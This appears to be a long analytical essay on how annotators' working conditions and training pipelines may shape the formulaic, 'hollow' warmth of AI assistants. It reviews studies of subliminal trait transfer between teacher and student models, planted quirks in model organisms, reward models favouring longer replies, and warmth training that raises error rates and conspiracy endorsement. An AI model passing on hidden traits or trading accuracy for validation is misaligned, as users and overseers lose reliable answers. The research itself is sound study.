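Dividing the number of raters by D gives the number of independent raters who would be equally informative. With 200 raters at each of five vendors and a correlation of 0.1, D is 20.9, so the 1,000 raters are as informative as about 48 independent ones. Hiring more people at the same five vendors could never raise that number above 50, so adding vendors would help more.

Clustering makes the average shift f × d harder to detect, though it does not change its size. With 1,000 independent raters giving one label each, the standard error of an even split is about 1.6 percentage points, so a shift of 3 points would be roughly at the edge of statistical significance. With an effective 48 raters, the standard error is 7.2 points, which would hide the shift. Clustering could also produce a shift by chance if several large teams leaned the same way. The correlation of 0.1 is only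 an illustration, since researchers have not measured it among raters of AI replies.

The usual quality checks would miss a shift that all the raters share. A developer typically tests a reward model on comparisons kept out of its training data, but if the same raters made those comparisons, reproducing their shift would raise the model's score. Statistical correction has a similar limit. *BA-DPO* (2026) presents a method for removing individual annotators' biases that relies on the differences between annotators, and acknowledges that preference data reveal these biases "only up to a common offset". A developer could discover that one vendor's raters like reassurance more than another's do, but not that both groups like it more than they would after a week off.

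### What strained raters would prefer

The equations work for a shift in any direction, so the prediction about warmth needs a separate argument. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to favor immediate, unconditional validation, a pattern they call "survival level emotional authenticity". They draw on research suggesting that people treat their own feelings as information when they evaluate something, and on attachment theory, in which distress makes people seek closeness and safety.

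The argument has a gap, because the rater is judging comfort meant for someone else. A distressed rater may well prefer the reply she would want to receive. But burnout includes detachment, and a detached rater might find a gushing reply irritating and choose a brisk one. Then d would be negative, and training would make the assistant cooler than rested raters would like. If strained raters were split between these reactions, much of the effect would cancel out.

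Even if the prediction is right, it applies to intense warmth, not hollow warmth. The predicted replies have few hedges, few mentions of coping strategies or therapy, and little formulaic clinical phrasing. A reply that gave the grieving man stock advice about being gentle with himself would be evidence against the prediction. The two kinds of warmth can overlap, but each needs its own evidence.

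Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions that could turn out false:

1. The longer raters have been exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
2. The pattern is strongest in replies to messages about trauma and loneliness, and weakest in replies to neutral questions.
3. Models trained with different raters under different conditions differ most on emotional messages and least on neutral ones.
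4. In replies to distress, affected models validate far more than they redirect the user toward help or problem solving.
5. When a message falls between emotional support and a safety refusal, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models tend to offer support instead of a stock refusal.

Only the prediction about exposure concerns the raters themselves, and testing it requires records that vendors and developers keep private. The other predictions concern finished models. The researchers compare them with a benchmark in which a developer trains for general friendliness and warmth rises equally on every subject. This benchmark seems too weak, because a developer who wanted a comforting assistant would presumably want it to comfort people in distress, not people asking about train times. Warmth concentrated on sad messages could therefore easily be deliberate. The researchers acknowledge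 that this pattern alone could not be attributed to the raters.

The proposed audit would give each model 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and ambiguous safety situations. It would collect at least five replies to each prompt, then repeat this without a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. A pilot to test whether the measures work would use three successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the new comparisons for Tulu 3's preference training, so a positive result could not show that tired people had chosen the preferred replies.

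Records of raters' choices would be more useful. If strain carried over from safety labeling, a rater's choices should depend on her earlier assignments. If the distress came from the comparisons themselves, her choices should drift as sad or violent prompts made up more of her recent work. The hypothesis would be weaker if choices stayed stable over time after adjusting for changes in topic, model version and instructions. Much of the documented strain among data workers comes from content moderation and safety labeling, so the size of f for preference comparisons is as uncertain as that of d.

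### Experiments on instructions, pay and time

Researchers have tested how some working conditions affect labels, though mostly on tasks with correct answers. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) had 307 people label 100 photographs of building entrances as accessible or inaccessible to wheelchair users. One group got only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Another got detailed rules, for instance that a ramp must have a handrail, and a third got an incomplete version of the rules. Half the participants could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 pay if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were correct.

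Accuracy was 85.6% with the full rules, 76.8% with the incomplete rules and 74.9% with the standard. The bonus made much less difference, as accuracy was 80.1% among people offered it and 78.2% among the rest. People with the full rules took 2.95 seconds per image, against 2.56 for those with the standard, and more of them said the instructions had helped a lot.

Part of the advantage Laux and colleagues found for rules comes from the answer key, because one of the researchers had labeled the images according to the same rules. Someone who called a ramp without a handrail accessible might have been making a sensible judgment, but that answer counted as an error. Letters of condolence have no such answer key, so a detailed rule could make raters more consistent without improving their choices.

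The small effect of the bonus is some evidence against a simple link between pay and quality. But the bonus was a one-time £3 reward for a task lasting a few minutes. Months of low pay might affect a rater's judgment through worry or lost sleep, which such a bonus could not reproduce.

Time has a clearer effect on judgments of text. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time were better at evaluating the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of texts than people who were rushed. The difference was highly significant (F(1, 381) = 23.29), although time explained only about 6% of the variation that the other factors in the analysis did not account for. Among people with enough time, those who could consult a language model throughout scored 34.0% on evaluating trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those with no access.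 The lower score is a reason for concern about the Google raters whose supervisors told them to ask Gemini instead of doing research.

A shorter time limit need not damage a dataset, however. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024) showed 30 crowd workers 250 pictures of dogs for 100, 1,000 or 2,500 milliseconds each and asked them to name the breed. The limit reduced accuracy less as viewing time grew, and majority voting still gave good labels. Workers' scores on a questionnaire about their feelings even favored the shorter limits. Majority voting works here because different people make different mistakes, so it would not help if hurried raters all used the same shortcut, such as looking only for the word "sorry".

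These experiments show that instructions and time can change labels. None of them measured whether a condition made people favor warmer replies, so they provide little evidence about the direction of d for sympathy.

### Direction or noise

The most relevant evidence on direction comes from hate-speech labeling, where annotators' standards appear to shift as they work. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports that the more statements annotators had already labeled, the less likely they were to label another as hateful or offensive. The effect was small but statistically significant. Annotators may have become used to ugly language, or they may have found "no" the easier answer. Either would shift labels in the same direction across annotators, as the rater-state hypothesis requires, but could happen without serious strain.

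Another of Beck's experiments shows how avoiding effort can bias errors in one direction. Annotators reviewed labels they believed an AI had produced, and they were less likely to correct an error if they had to supply the right value. A rating form could have a similar effect. If raters had to write a justification only when they marked down a sympathetic reply, tired raters might mark down fewer such replies.

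Other studies find changes that differ from person to person. In one set of image labels, 2,571 crowd workers each labeled 200 pictures, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) reports that some workers' accuracy changed considerably during the session. One was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply. The researchers chose this worker because the change was so clear, so the case doesn't show how common such a collapse is. Mislabeling pictures also adds noise unless workers fall back on the same wrong answers.

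*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labeled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, rising consistently for two of the three. The researchers interpret long runs as a sign of working on autopilot. In preference comparisons, a rater who kept clicking the left-hand reply would add only noise if the software placed the replies at random. But a rater on autopilot could instead follow a shortcut, such as choosing whichever reply opens with sympathy. Her clicks would vary between left and right as usual, but her choices would favor one style.

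Reactions to style may drift less within a session than from one day to another. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether contrasts in research papers, such as sentences beginning "Rather than", were annoying. They unknowingly judged 80 items twice. One kept the same label on 61 and the other on 67, and few labels changed to or from "annoying". The second annotator labeled contrasts annoying at a steady rate within each of two batches. Between the batches, which the annotators labeled on different days, that rate rose from 5.6% to 10.0% for the most recent papers. The rise could come from a change in mood or standard, or from chance, since it involves only one person. An audit that checked only for drift within a shift would miss it.

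The previous item can also affect a rater's label. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found that annotators could become more or less likely to repeat a label they had just used, and that a poor item could raise or lower the next item's score. Shuffling the order of items for each rater should make most of these effects cancel out, but it would not cancel a gradual change in raters' preferences.

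On balance, small directional drifts occur, but most of the measured change looks like individual noise. None of these studies compared choices between two sympathetic replies before and after a hard week. If d were 0.15, an experiment could detect it with roughly 170 independent choices from strained raters and another 170 from rested ones. Detecting a d of 0.02 would take nearly 10,000 from each group.

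### How firmly raters hold their preferences

Raters' preferences between AI replies are unstable even without unusual strain. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked 33 graduate students to judge pairs of replies from Anthropic's early training data. Two students given the same pair picked the same option, which could be "no preference", 59% of the time. Each student also scored the replies one by one at a different time. The preference implied by these scores matched the student's direct choice only 60% of the time, so students were barely more consistent with themselves than with each other. The instructions were deliberately vague, which probably lowered both figures.

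Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if someone reversed their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of replies. For four of the pairs, Wu presented the rejected reply on the next page as the person's choice and asked them to justify it. People failed to object in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One person had chosen a reply explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate.

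Psychologists call this choice blindness. The result suggests that written justifications are a poor check on a rater's state. A rater whose taste changed during a hard month could probably give convincing reasons for her new choices without realizing that she would once have chosen differently. The result does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, since rating software normally records the choice before anyone could swap it. Some participants also justified the reply they had actually chosen, or mentioned the swap in a later questionnaire.

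Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use two existing datasets of human judgments about AI to argue in *Position* that inconsistent raters can also lean in a particular direction. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These effects are much larger than the shift in the worked example. However, the analysis compares different people, so the inconsistent annotators may always have judged differently or may have understood the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, and those two would choose different letters for the grieving man even if both were well rested.

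Noise can still influence what a reward model learns. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons after swapping the chosen and rejected replies in a random share of pairs. Swapping about 16% of pairs halved the average score gap in a model with 86 million parameters, and swapping about 33% halved it in one with 2 billion. With 10% of pairs swapped, accuracy on the usual test fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer could easily overlook a shift in one direction that affected 3% of labels.

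Errors on close decisions did the most harm. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, 40% of the smaller model's preferences on test pairs reversed, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the 30% with the largest gaps. Hurried raters are presumably most likely to guess on close pairs, such as two letters that both sound kind.

The reward models also relied more on superficial features as the labels became noisier. The correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. Random choices, like those of the contractor who stopped reading the replies, may therefore weaken the preference data and also make the reward model favor longer replies. Careless rating could then raise a letter's score for having three more sympathetic sentences, even if none of the raters preferred it.

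## What filters, dilutes or replaces the workers' contribution

Any trace of the contractor's tiredness in her letter to the grieving man has to survive several steps to reach the assistant. A reviewer checks the letter, a model may rewrite it, and the developer may discard it or mix it with a million replies that no person wrote. Later training can then strengthen or erase whatever the assistant learned from it.

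### Review and editing

Review lowers the share of hollow letters only if reviewers reject them more often than attentive ones. If reviewers pass a fraction p of the hollow letters and q of the attentive ones, review multiplies the odds that a letter is hollow by p/q. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of submitted letters are hollow. If reviewers pass half of these and 90% of the rest, the hollow share falls to about 12%. But a hollow letter that follows the style guide point by point is easy to approve, while an attentive one that skips the condolences to get to the phone call may break a rule. If reviewers passed 95% of the hollow letters and 80% of the attentive ones, the hollow share would rise to about 23%, so strict review can make the problem worse.

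Editing has a more predictable effect. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta had a language model rewrite some answers in Llama 3's image-related training data to improve their language. Such rewriting would probably remove the small signs of fatigue found in the emergency physicians' notes, such as a missing "I think". It would improve the wording of a hollow letter without adding substance, and it would not add an opening sentence for the phone call unless the rewriting model also worked out what the man needed.

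### Selecting the best replies

In 2023 a developer could still base an assistant's fine-tuning largely on replies from vendors. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta set aside millions of examples from outside datasets and got notably better results with far fewer examples from its own vendors, stopping after 27,540. Meta also found that data from different vendors could produce markedly different model performance. This is some evidence that how a vendor organizes the work can affect the finished model, although vendors also differ in whom they recruit, and Meta was describing performance, not warmth.

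Meta's researchers then compared 180 handwritten replies with replies from the model trained on such data. The model's replies were often about as good, so the researchers concluded that they could shift effort from writing to preference comparisons. They eventually collected more than a million comparisons.

In later rounds, the latest version of the model generated several replies to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and Meta trained the next version on the highest-scoring reply. The contractor's letter would no longer be in the data, but the model generating the replies would have learned from letters like hers.

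The reward model determines how much this selection removes. Suppose the assistant writes a hollow letter 30% of the time and K is 10. If the reward model always scored attentive letters higher, a hollow one would win only when all ten were hollow, a probability of 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If its scores were unrelated to whether a letter was hollow, hollow letters would still win 30% of the time. If it always scored hollow letters higher, they would win 97% of the time.

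Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched raters' choices on 81% of pairs where they rated one reply significantly better. It matched only 53%, barely better than chance, where they rated the difference negligible or were unsure. A hurried rater may well see little difference between two kind letters, and selection would then leave the share of hollow letters about the same. Meta also trained its smaller models on the largest model's selected replies, so the largest model's habits could spread to the smaller ones.

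### What later training changes

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) traced when models acquire their positions on contested subjects by testing them at many points during training with 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. During fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, a small Llama 3 model became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration. Nearly all of that change came in the first tenth of the fine-tuning.

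Standard preference training afterward usually changed the models' positions much less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to common datasets, in which the preferred and rejected replies tend to take the same position. When they built pairs with clearly different positions, preference training did change the models. Tone may work the same way. If both candidate letters ignore the brother, the rater's choice between them can't teach the model to mention him.

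Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains a formula for what reinforcement learning does to a habit left by fine-tuning. Let π be the share of replies that show the habit and L the logarithm of its odds. If replies with the habit score g standard deviations above the alternatives, then

dL/dt ≈ 2cgπ(1 − π),

where t is training time and c is a constant for the training recipe. A habit the judge rewards spreads and one it penalizes dies out. If g is near zero, the habit stays about as common as fine-tuning left it. Rare habits also change slowly. At 2% of replies, the rate of change is about a thirteenth of what it is at 50%.

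Reflection AI tested the approach on 318 training runs. A version of the formula that predicts the reward itself, with its constant fitted to a single run, gave predicted gains that correlated at 0.79 with the actual ones. The developers used such forecasts to find and suppress unwanted habits, including heavily templated replies. A developer who noticed stock condolences could presumably suppress them in the same way, but if the judge neither rewards nor penalizes them, reinforcement learning will leave them in place.

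### How little of the text people write

Recent open recipes contain much less human writing than Llama 2's did. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose fine-tuning data include 302,406 prompts from WildChat and 7,132 from OpenAssistant, a set of volunteer-written conversations. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) puts the total at 2.1 million examples, so OpenAssistant supplies about 0.3%. The full human share may be higher, because the developers also tested a mix that included Aya's volunteer-written data. They replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replies in the older data with replies from GPT-4.1.

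Beam's developers started with real users' prompts from WildChat, then had one model play the user and another the assistant for up to 32 turns. They also used handwritten examples, along with model-written ones, to teach Beam what it is and who made it. Together, these made up 0.48% of the fine-tuning examples and 0.01% of the tokens.

Other developers reuse existing datasets. *Motif 3* (2026) reports fine-tuning data drawn mainly from the Nemotron family of public datasets, supplemented with collected and synthetic text. A flaw in a popular dataset can therefore reach many models, whoever wrote it. *It's All Training* (2026) goes furthest in removing the demonstration writer. Its training text is entirely synthetic and includes instruction following from the start, so the model needs no separate stage of demonstrations. On multiple-choice tests, a 600-million-parameter model trained this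 way scored 16 to 17 points higher than two models trained on ordinary documents and then on about 100,000 conversations.

Traces of the writers' working conditions could affect a model even if they appear in only a small share of its training data. The first-person reflections that Minder and colleagues added to pretraining made up only about 0.55% of the tokens, yet they changed which values the model ranked highest. Researchers who plant quirks in models, such as a tendency to bring up Italian food, also use small amounts of data. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), the altered examples made up 1.2% to 2.4% of the preference data. But those reflections and quirks were designed to be consistent, and tired writers' letters would not be. Letters of condolence are also probably a small part of any general dataset.

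All of these are open models. The companies with the most widely used assistants publish less about their training data, and human writing could make up more of it, particularly in specialist fields. Vendors such as Mercor would be unlikely to pay tens of thousands of professionals if developers had no use for their work.

### When the worker lets a chatbot write

Time pressure can also lead workers to have a chatbot write the demonstration. A contractor with four minutes left can paste the user's message into a chatbot and submit its answer. Her tiredness then doesn't affect the wording, because she didn't write it.

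In September 2026, Cox reported in 404 Media that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed multiple contractors for using AI on the job. Some of the projects involve more than ten thousand people. One contractor said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". The report shows that some contractors use AI but not how many, and the dismissals don't include those who hide it well.

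Other contractors check whether writers have used AI. An internal document bans detection software as unreliable and instructs them to judge the overall pattern of someone's work. They look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and tasks finished very quickly. A worn-out human writer could show some of the same signs, since stock phrases are repetitive and quick to type. Reviewers might therefore accidentally remove some hollow letters written by humans. They might also drive away honest writers, as the accusations against Clara and B suggest.

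There is little evidence that deadlines cause workers to use chatbots. The dismissed contractor who found no joy in the work told Cox, "I just needed a little boost", which sounds more like low morale than a lack of time. The Google raters whose supervisors told them to ask Gemini and move on are a clearer case of time pressure. Much of the OpenAI work Cox describes is also rating and critique, where a chatbot would replace the worker's judgment rather than her writing.

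When a chatbot writes the demonstration, the new model copies an earlier assistant's persona. Bhatia and colleagues think something like this explains why their WildChat models became so neutral, since GPT-3.5 wrote many of the replies in that collection and tended to avoid taking sides. An assistant could pick up stock condolences in the same way. If a contractor had pasted them from an older model, someone who traced them to her submission might wrongly blame her long shift.

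### Setting the tone without a demonstration writer

Developers can also deliberately leave out the demonstration writer. In AI feedback, a model replaces human raters and judges replies according to written principles. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a complete method of this kind for shaping an assistant's character. They created 11 personas, including sarcastic, remorseful and "loving" ones, in each of three existing open models.

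For each persona, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements. In one, the humorous persona describes finding thoughtful ways to bring levity to serious topics. They gave the statements to a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, and told it to answer a set of prompts in character. The model they were training answered the same prompts without the statements. They then trained it with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from preference comparisons without a separate reward model. They always treated the teacher's reply as the better one, without having a rater choose between the two.

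Next, the newly trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on itself, such as a biography describing its character and values, and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers fine-tuned it further on these 12,000 texts. People had written the short list of statements and some of the prompts, but none of the replies.

To see what had changed, Maiya and colleagues repeatedly offered each model two traits from a list of about 150, told it to adopt one without naming it, and had another model identify the choice. The three models' rankings of the traits correlated at 0.44 on average before the training and 0.87 after it. If contractors' habits had given each model a somewhat different manner, character training covered over much of that difference, at least the part that single words like "supportive" can capture. A supportive letter that ignores the brother and one that helps with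 the phone call would probably get the same label.

The method could also produce hollow warmth without a tired worker. The researchers describe the loving persona as "validating feelings and offering kind, hopeful support". An assistant trained on that description might validate the man's grief at length and never get to the call. With this method, ten sentences affect every reply, so a careless choice in writing them would matter far more than one contractor's careless letter.

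### How an old trace could persist

Even if no contractor writes for a new model, an older model that learned from contractors may generate its training data or score its replies. The most obvious way for habits to pass between them is imitation. If the older model's text contains stock phrases of sympathy, the newer model learns to use them. This happens whether or not the two models are related, and filters could in principle catch it because the habit is visible in the text.

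Subliminal learning is a stranger possibility, in which a trait passes through text that appears to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love some animal, then have it continue sequences of numbers.
2. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers.
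3. They fine-tune a student model on the rest and ask for its favorite animal.

In one of their versions, the student's answers mentioned wolves 50% of the time, compared with 9% before training.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original experiments, this transfer required the teacher and student to share a base model or behave very similarly. There is a mathematical reason to expect this, because if the two start from the same parameters, a small enough step toward imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher on the trait. This guarantee does not hold for models with different parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animals in both directions between OLMo and Qwen models and found no transfer.

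A preference may pass from teacher to student without a shared base model, but sharing one makes a large difference. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small models. Among the trials in which the student beat every untreated control, the median rise in the preference was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 0.8 points when they were Pythia models with different starting parameters and a different order of training data, and 2.5 points between Pythia and OLMo.

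Vo and colleagues tested how long a trait lasts across generations of models. They trained a model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the same base model on numbers the first one generated, and repeated this for ten generations. The first model mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original base model never mentioned them. Without the standard system prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, although its internal activity still leaned toward them.

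Nief and colleagues consider the whole effect fragile. Their wolf result fell from 50% to 13% when they tested the student without the system prompt used in training. It also disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small add-on to the model. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all the parameters of a small model, so whether the effect depends on LoRA remains in dispute.

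Two variants come closer to real training. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary sentences, and a strict filter kept only faithful paraphrases. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by about 19 points when the sentences were unrelated to it and by about 18 when they contradicted it. A model that rewrites contractors' letters could therefore pass on its own preferences without changing the letters' meaning. However, the experiment covered only teachers and students with the same base model.

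A judge can also pass on a preference through scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write invented words or numbers while a judge with a favorite animal scored the output. The students picked up the preference in 17 of 48 settings. The shifts were small, and the researchers detected none when the judge came from another model family. Preferences for rude, harsh or persuasive answers could also pass from judge to student.

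Developers come closest to meeting the shared-base condition when they train new versions of a model on older versions' output, as Reflection AI often did for Beam. Olmo 3's use of GPT-4.1 does not meet it. The planted preferences were also extreme, and a contractor's fatigue would leave a far weaker trait to pass on. Hollow warmth doesn't need a hidden channel to spread, because stock sympathy is visible in the replies and any model can imitate it.

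### From writing replies to writing criteria

As models took over the writing of replies, some human work moved to writing rubrics, the lists of criteria that a judge model uses to score replies. For some of Beam's fine-tuning data, vendors supplied tasks based on long documents and human-written rubrics to go with them. In part of its reinforcement learning, vendor tasks came with about 22 criteria each, and a reply earned a reward only if it met every one.

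The contractor might now receive the man's message and a request to list what a good answer must do. If she has time, she might write that the reply should suggest a first sentence for the call and take account of the years of silence. If she is tired, she might write that it should acknowledge his loss and sound compassionate, which would suit any bereavement. The judge would then give full marks to a letter with nothing specific to him. A careless criterion could do more damage than a careless demonstration, which is only one example, because the criterion applies to every reply the model tries for that prompt.

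Like rating, this work involves little emotional labor, but fatigue, boredom and a short deadline could still make her criteria generic.

Developers can't yet leave writing the criteria for evaluating replies entirely to models. *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) tested several ways of generating criteria automatically, and the best one recovered only 46% of the requirements that people had written for one benchmark. Its criteria also worked less well than human ones, by about 22 percentage points on that benchmark and 4 on a health benchmark.

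People also still set the standard for the models that scored Beam's conversations. Every two weeks, Reflection AI collected new human ratings of replies to 200 to 300 prompts and used them to adjust those models. Annotators rated nine qualities, including tone and whether the reply understood the user's implicit needs. An attentive annotator would mark the stock letter down for missing those needs. But the scores for the different qualities mostly rose and fell together. Reflection AI takes this as a sign of a single underlying quality, though annotators who formed a quick overall impression and scored every quality to match would produce the same pattern.

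Five people rated each pair, and Reflection AI averaged the three ratings that agreed most. This excludes erratic ratings but can also exclude careful ones. For example, if three hurried annotators liked a letter's gentle opening and two others noticed that it never mentioned the phone call, the average would leave out those two.

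## What has been measured in the warmth of trained assistants

The hypothesis is meant to explain hollow warmth in assistants, so it would lose much of its point if their warmth suited people well. Users' complaints suggest that it doesn't, but readers who don't know who wrote a sympathetic reply usually prefer the model's to a person's.

### Readers' ratings

For *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, researchers used Upwork to hire 33 people with degrees in psychology or a related field, and used the replies of 27 of them. These writers and three models, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, answered the same 101 Reddit posts about troubles with partners, family, work and mental health. Five hundred other people rated the replies for empathy on a five-point scale without knowing who had written them. The human replies averaged 3.71, and each model's replies averaged between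 4.14 and 4.20.

This result is typical. The researchers cite one review in which all 19 comparisons favored AI and another in which 13 of 15 studies did. Models have even outscored trained crisis responders.

The Upwork writers did much the same job as demonstration writers. They were paid to write sympathetic replies to strangers and were told to give the best empathic response they could. Their conditions were decent, since they set their own rates of $18 to $30 an hour and spent about ten minutes on each reply. If models had simply learned to sympathize the way exhausted contractors do, these writers should have outperformed the models.

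The ratings are limited, though. Like the raters who help train models, these raters were judging comfort meant for someone else. A stranger can see that a letter to the grieving man sounds kind and follows his story, but not whether it helps him when he has to phone his brother. Each rater also saw only four to eight replies, by several writers, which is too few to notice if one writer always did the same thing.

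*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that people feel less heard when they believe a reply came from an AI than when they believe a comparable one came from a person. Believing that a reply came from an AI can therefore be enough to make it seem hollow. This probably explains some complaints about assistants' sympathy, and better working conditions for contractors would not resolve those complaints.

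The same researchers had 968 people comfort a language model playing someone with realistic troubles, across 2,904 text conversations. Participants said they felt empathy but systematically failed to express it, and personalized feedback from an AI coach improved their messages. This is the reverse of surface acting, in which people display a feeling they don't have. A contractor who takes the time to imagine the user might still write a poor reply.

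### A shared template

The template study also used its ten empathy tactics as labels to search for sequences of tactics that fitted as many model replies as possible. In the resulting pattern, a reply may open with an expression of feeling, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that". It then restates what the person said and validates their feelings, in either order and sometimes more than once. Advice and information follow, mixed with more restatement and reassurance.

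The researchers then tested the pattern on 1,000 new Reddit posts and three newer models. For the human responses, they used the most upvoted comment of at least 100 words under each post.

| Writer | Replies that fit the template | Share of a fitting reply it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Paid psychology graduates | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 | 90% | 92% |
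| Reddit commenters | 6% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 | 60% | 81% |

Model sympathy is clearly formulaic, but that doesn't make it hollow. Nearly every model reply restated something the person had said, which the contractor's stock condolences failed to do. A letter could fit the template and still help the man by mentioning his dead father and silent brother, telling him that his nerves make sense, and suggesting an opening sentence for the call.

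In the researchers' own example, a reply is both specific and generic. Someone had written about rages over a video game that led to self-harm. GPT-4 Turbo's reply mentions the rage, the game and the self-harm, then offers six numbered tips, including breaks, deep breathing, exercise and a therapist. The opening would make no sense under another person's post, but most of the tips would suit anyone with a temper. A crude test for hollow warmth, which checks only whether the whole reply could be pasted under another post, would therefore pass this reply too easily.

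The researchers point out that a reply built the same way for every kind of trouble must be ignoring some feature of the situation. They can't tell from their labels how much this matters, because a piece of a reply is labelled "advice" whether or not it is useful. Measuring hollow warmth would require judging each piece against what the person needed.

Paid writers' replies fitted the template far more often than those of Reddit users who commented because they wanted to. The Reddit users talked about their own experiences in 68% of replies, the paid writers in 17%, and the first three models in none. Writing sympathy to order may make it more uniform, even on decent pay. But the paid writers had studied psychology, where they may have learned to restate and validate, and the researchers can't rule out that a few used AI. The researchers had also developed the template partly from the paid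 writers' replies.

Models from three developers share the template, so working conditions at one company or vendor are an unlikely cause. A shared cause would have to be something like similar guidelines, raters with similar tastes, or training on each other's output. In the first set of replies, the tactics people used most were also the ones models used most, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models seem to have made common human tactics nearly universal. Preference training could produce that by amplifying a slight majority taste, even without rater fatigue.

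### Repetition over a conversation

A template may do less harm in a single reply than in a long exchange. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, applied the same ten tactics to 322 real emotional conversations between users and GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 or Llama 2. They compared these with 50 conversations in which a person gave the support. For each tactic T, they measured what they call stickiness,

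P(T appears in this reply | T appeared in the previous reply).

The average was 0.27 for people and between 0.50 and 0.56 for the models.

Part of this difference arises because models use some tactics so often that they would appear in consecutive replies by chance. Advice, for example, appeared in 64% to 89% of the models' replies. Zhan and colleagues therefore measured how often a tactic appeared when the previous reply had lacked it. Whether the previous reply contained the tactic made little difference for people but a large one for the models. The models are old, and the human conversations were few and involved different people in distress, so the exact ratio may not hold for current assistants.

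If the grieving man replies that he doesn't want suggestions tonight and would like to talk about his father, a friend would probably ask what his father was like. The models asked questions in 25% to 34% of their replies, compared with 42% for human supporters. An assistant that validates him and returns to tips for the phone call is showing hollow warmth in the full sense, because it repeats caring language that no longer matches what he needs.

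Users seem to notice when an assistant repeats its tactics. Those whose assistant did so more were less willing to talk to it again, though the correlation was only −0.29. A standard automatic measure of similarity in meaning did not detect this repetition, scoring consecutive replies at about 0.86 for models and 0.87 for people.

Zhan and colleagues also reduced the repetition. They trained two small models with a reward for empathy plus a reward for changing tactics. If P is the mix of tactics in the previous reply and Q is the mix in the new one, the second reward is

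Σₖ Q(k) log(Q(k)/P(k)),

summed over the ten tactics and capped at 5. It is zero when the two mixes are identical and grows as they diverge. In the larger model, repetition fell by 26%, and empathy scores rose by about 25% on average across both. The judge of empathy was itself a language model, which the researchers had checked against experts. A developer can evidently fix some of the repetition by changing what training rewards, whatever caused it in the first place.

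### Training a model to be warmer

Making an assistant warmer can make it less useful to someone in distress. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real chatbot conversations and rewrote each chatbot reply to be warmer without changing its content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten pairs, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o.

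Researchers who had trained models to be warmer checked the result by using GPT-2 to calculate whether each reply was more probable after "The friend said" or "The stranger said". They then tested how accurately the models answered factual and medical questions and whether the models would promote conspiracy theories. The original models, before the warmth training, had error rates of 4% to 35%.

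Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. In the main statistical analysis, the average increase was 7.4 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.

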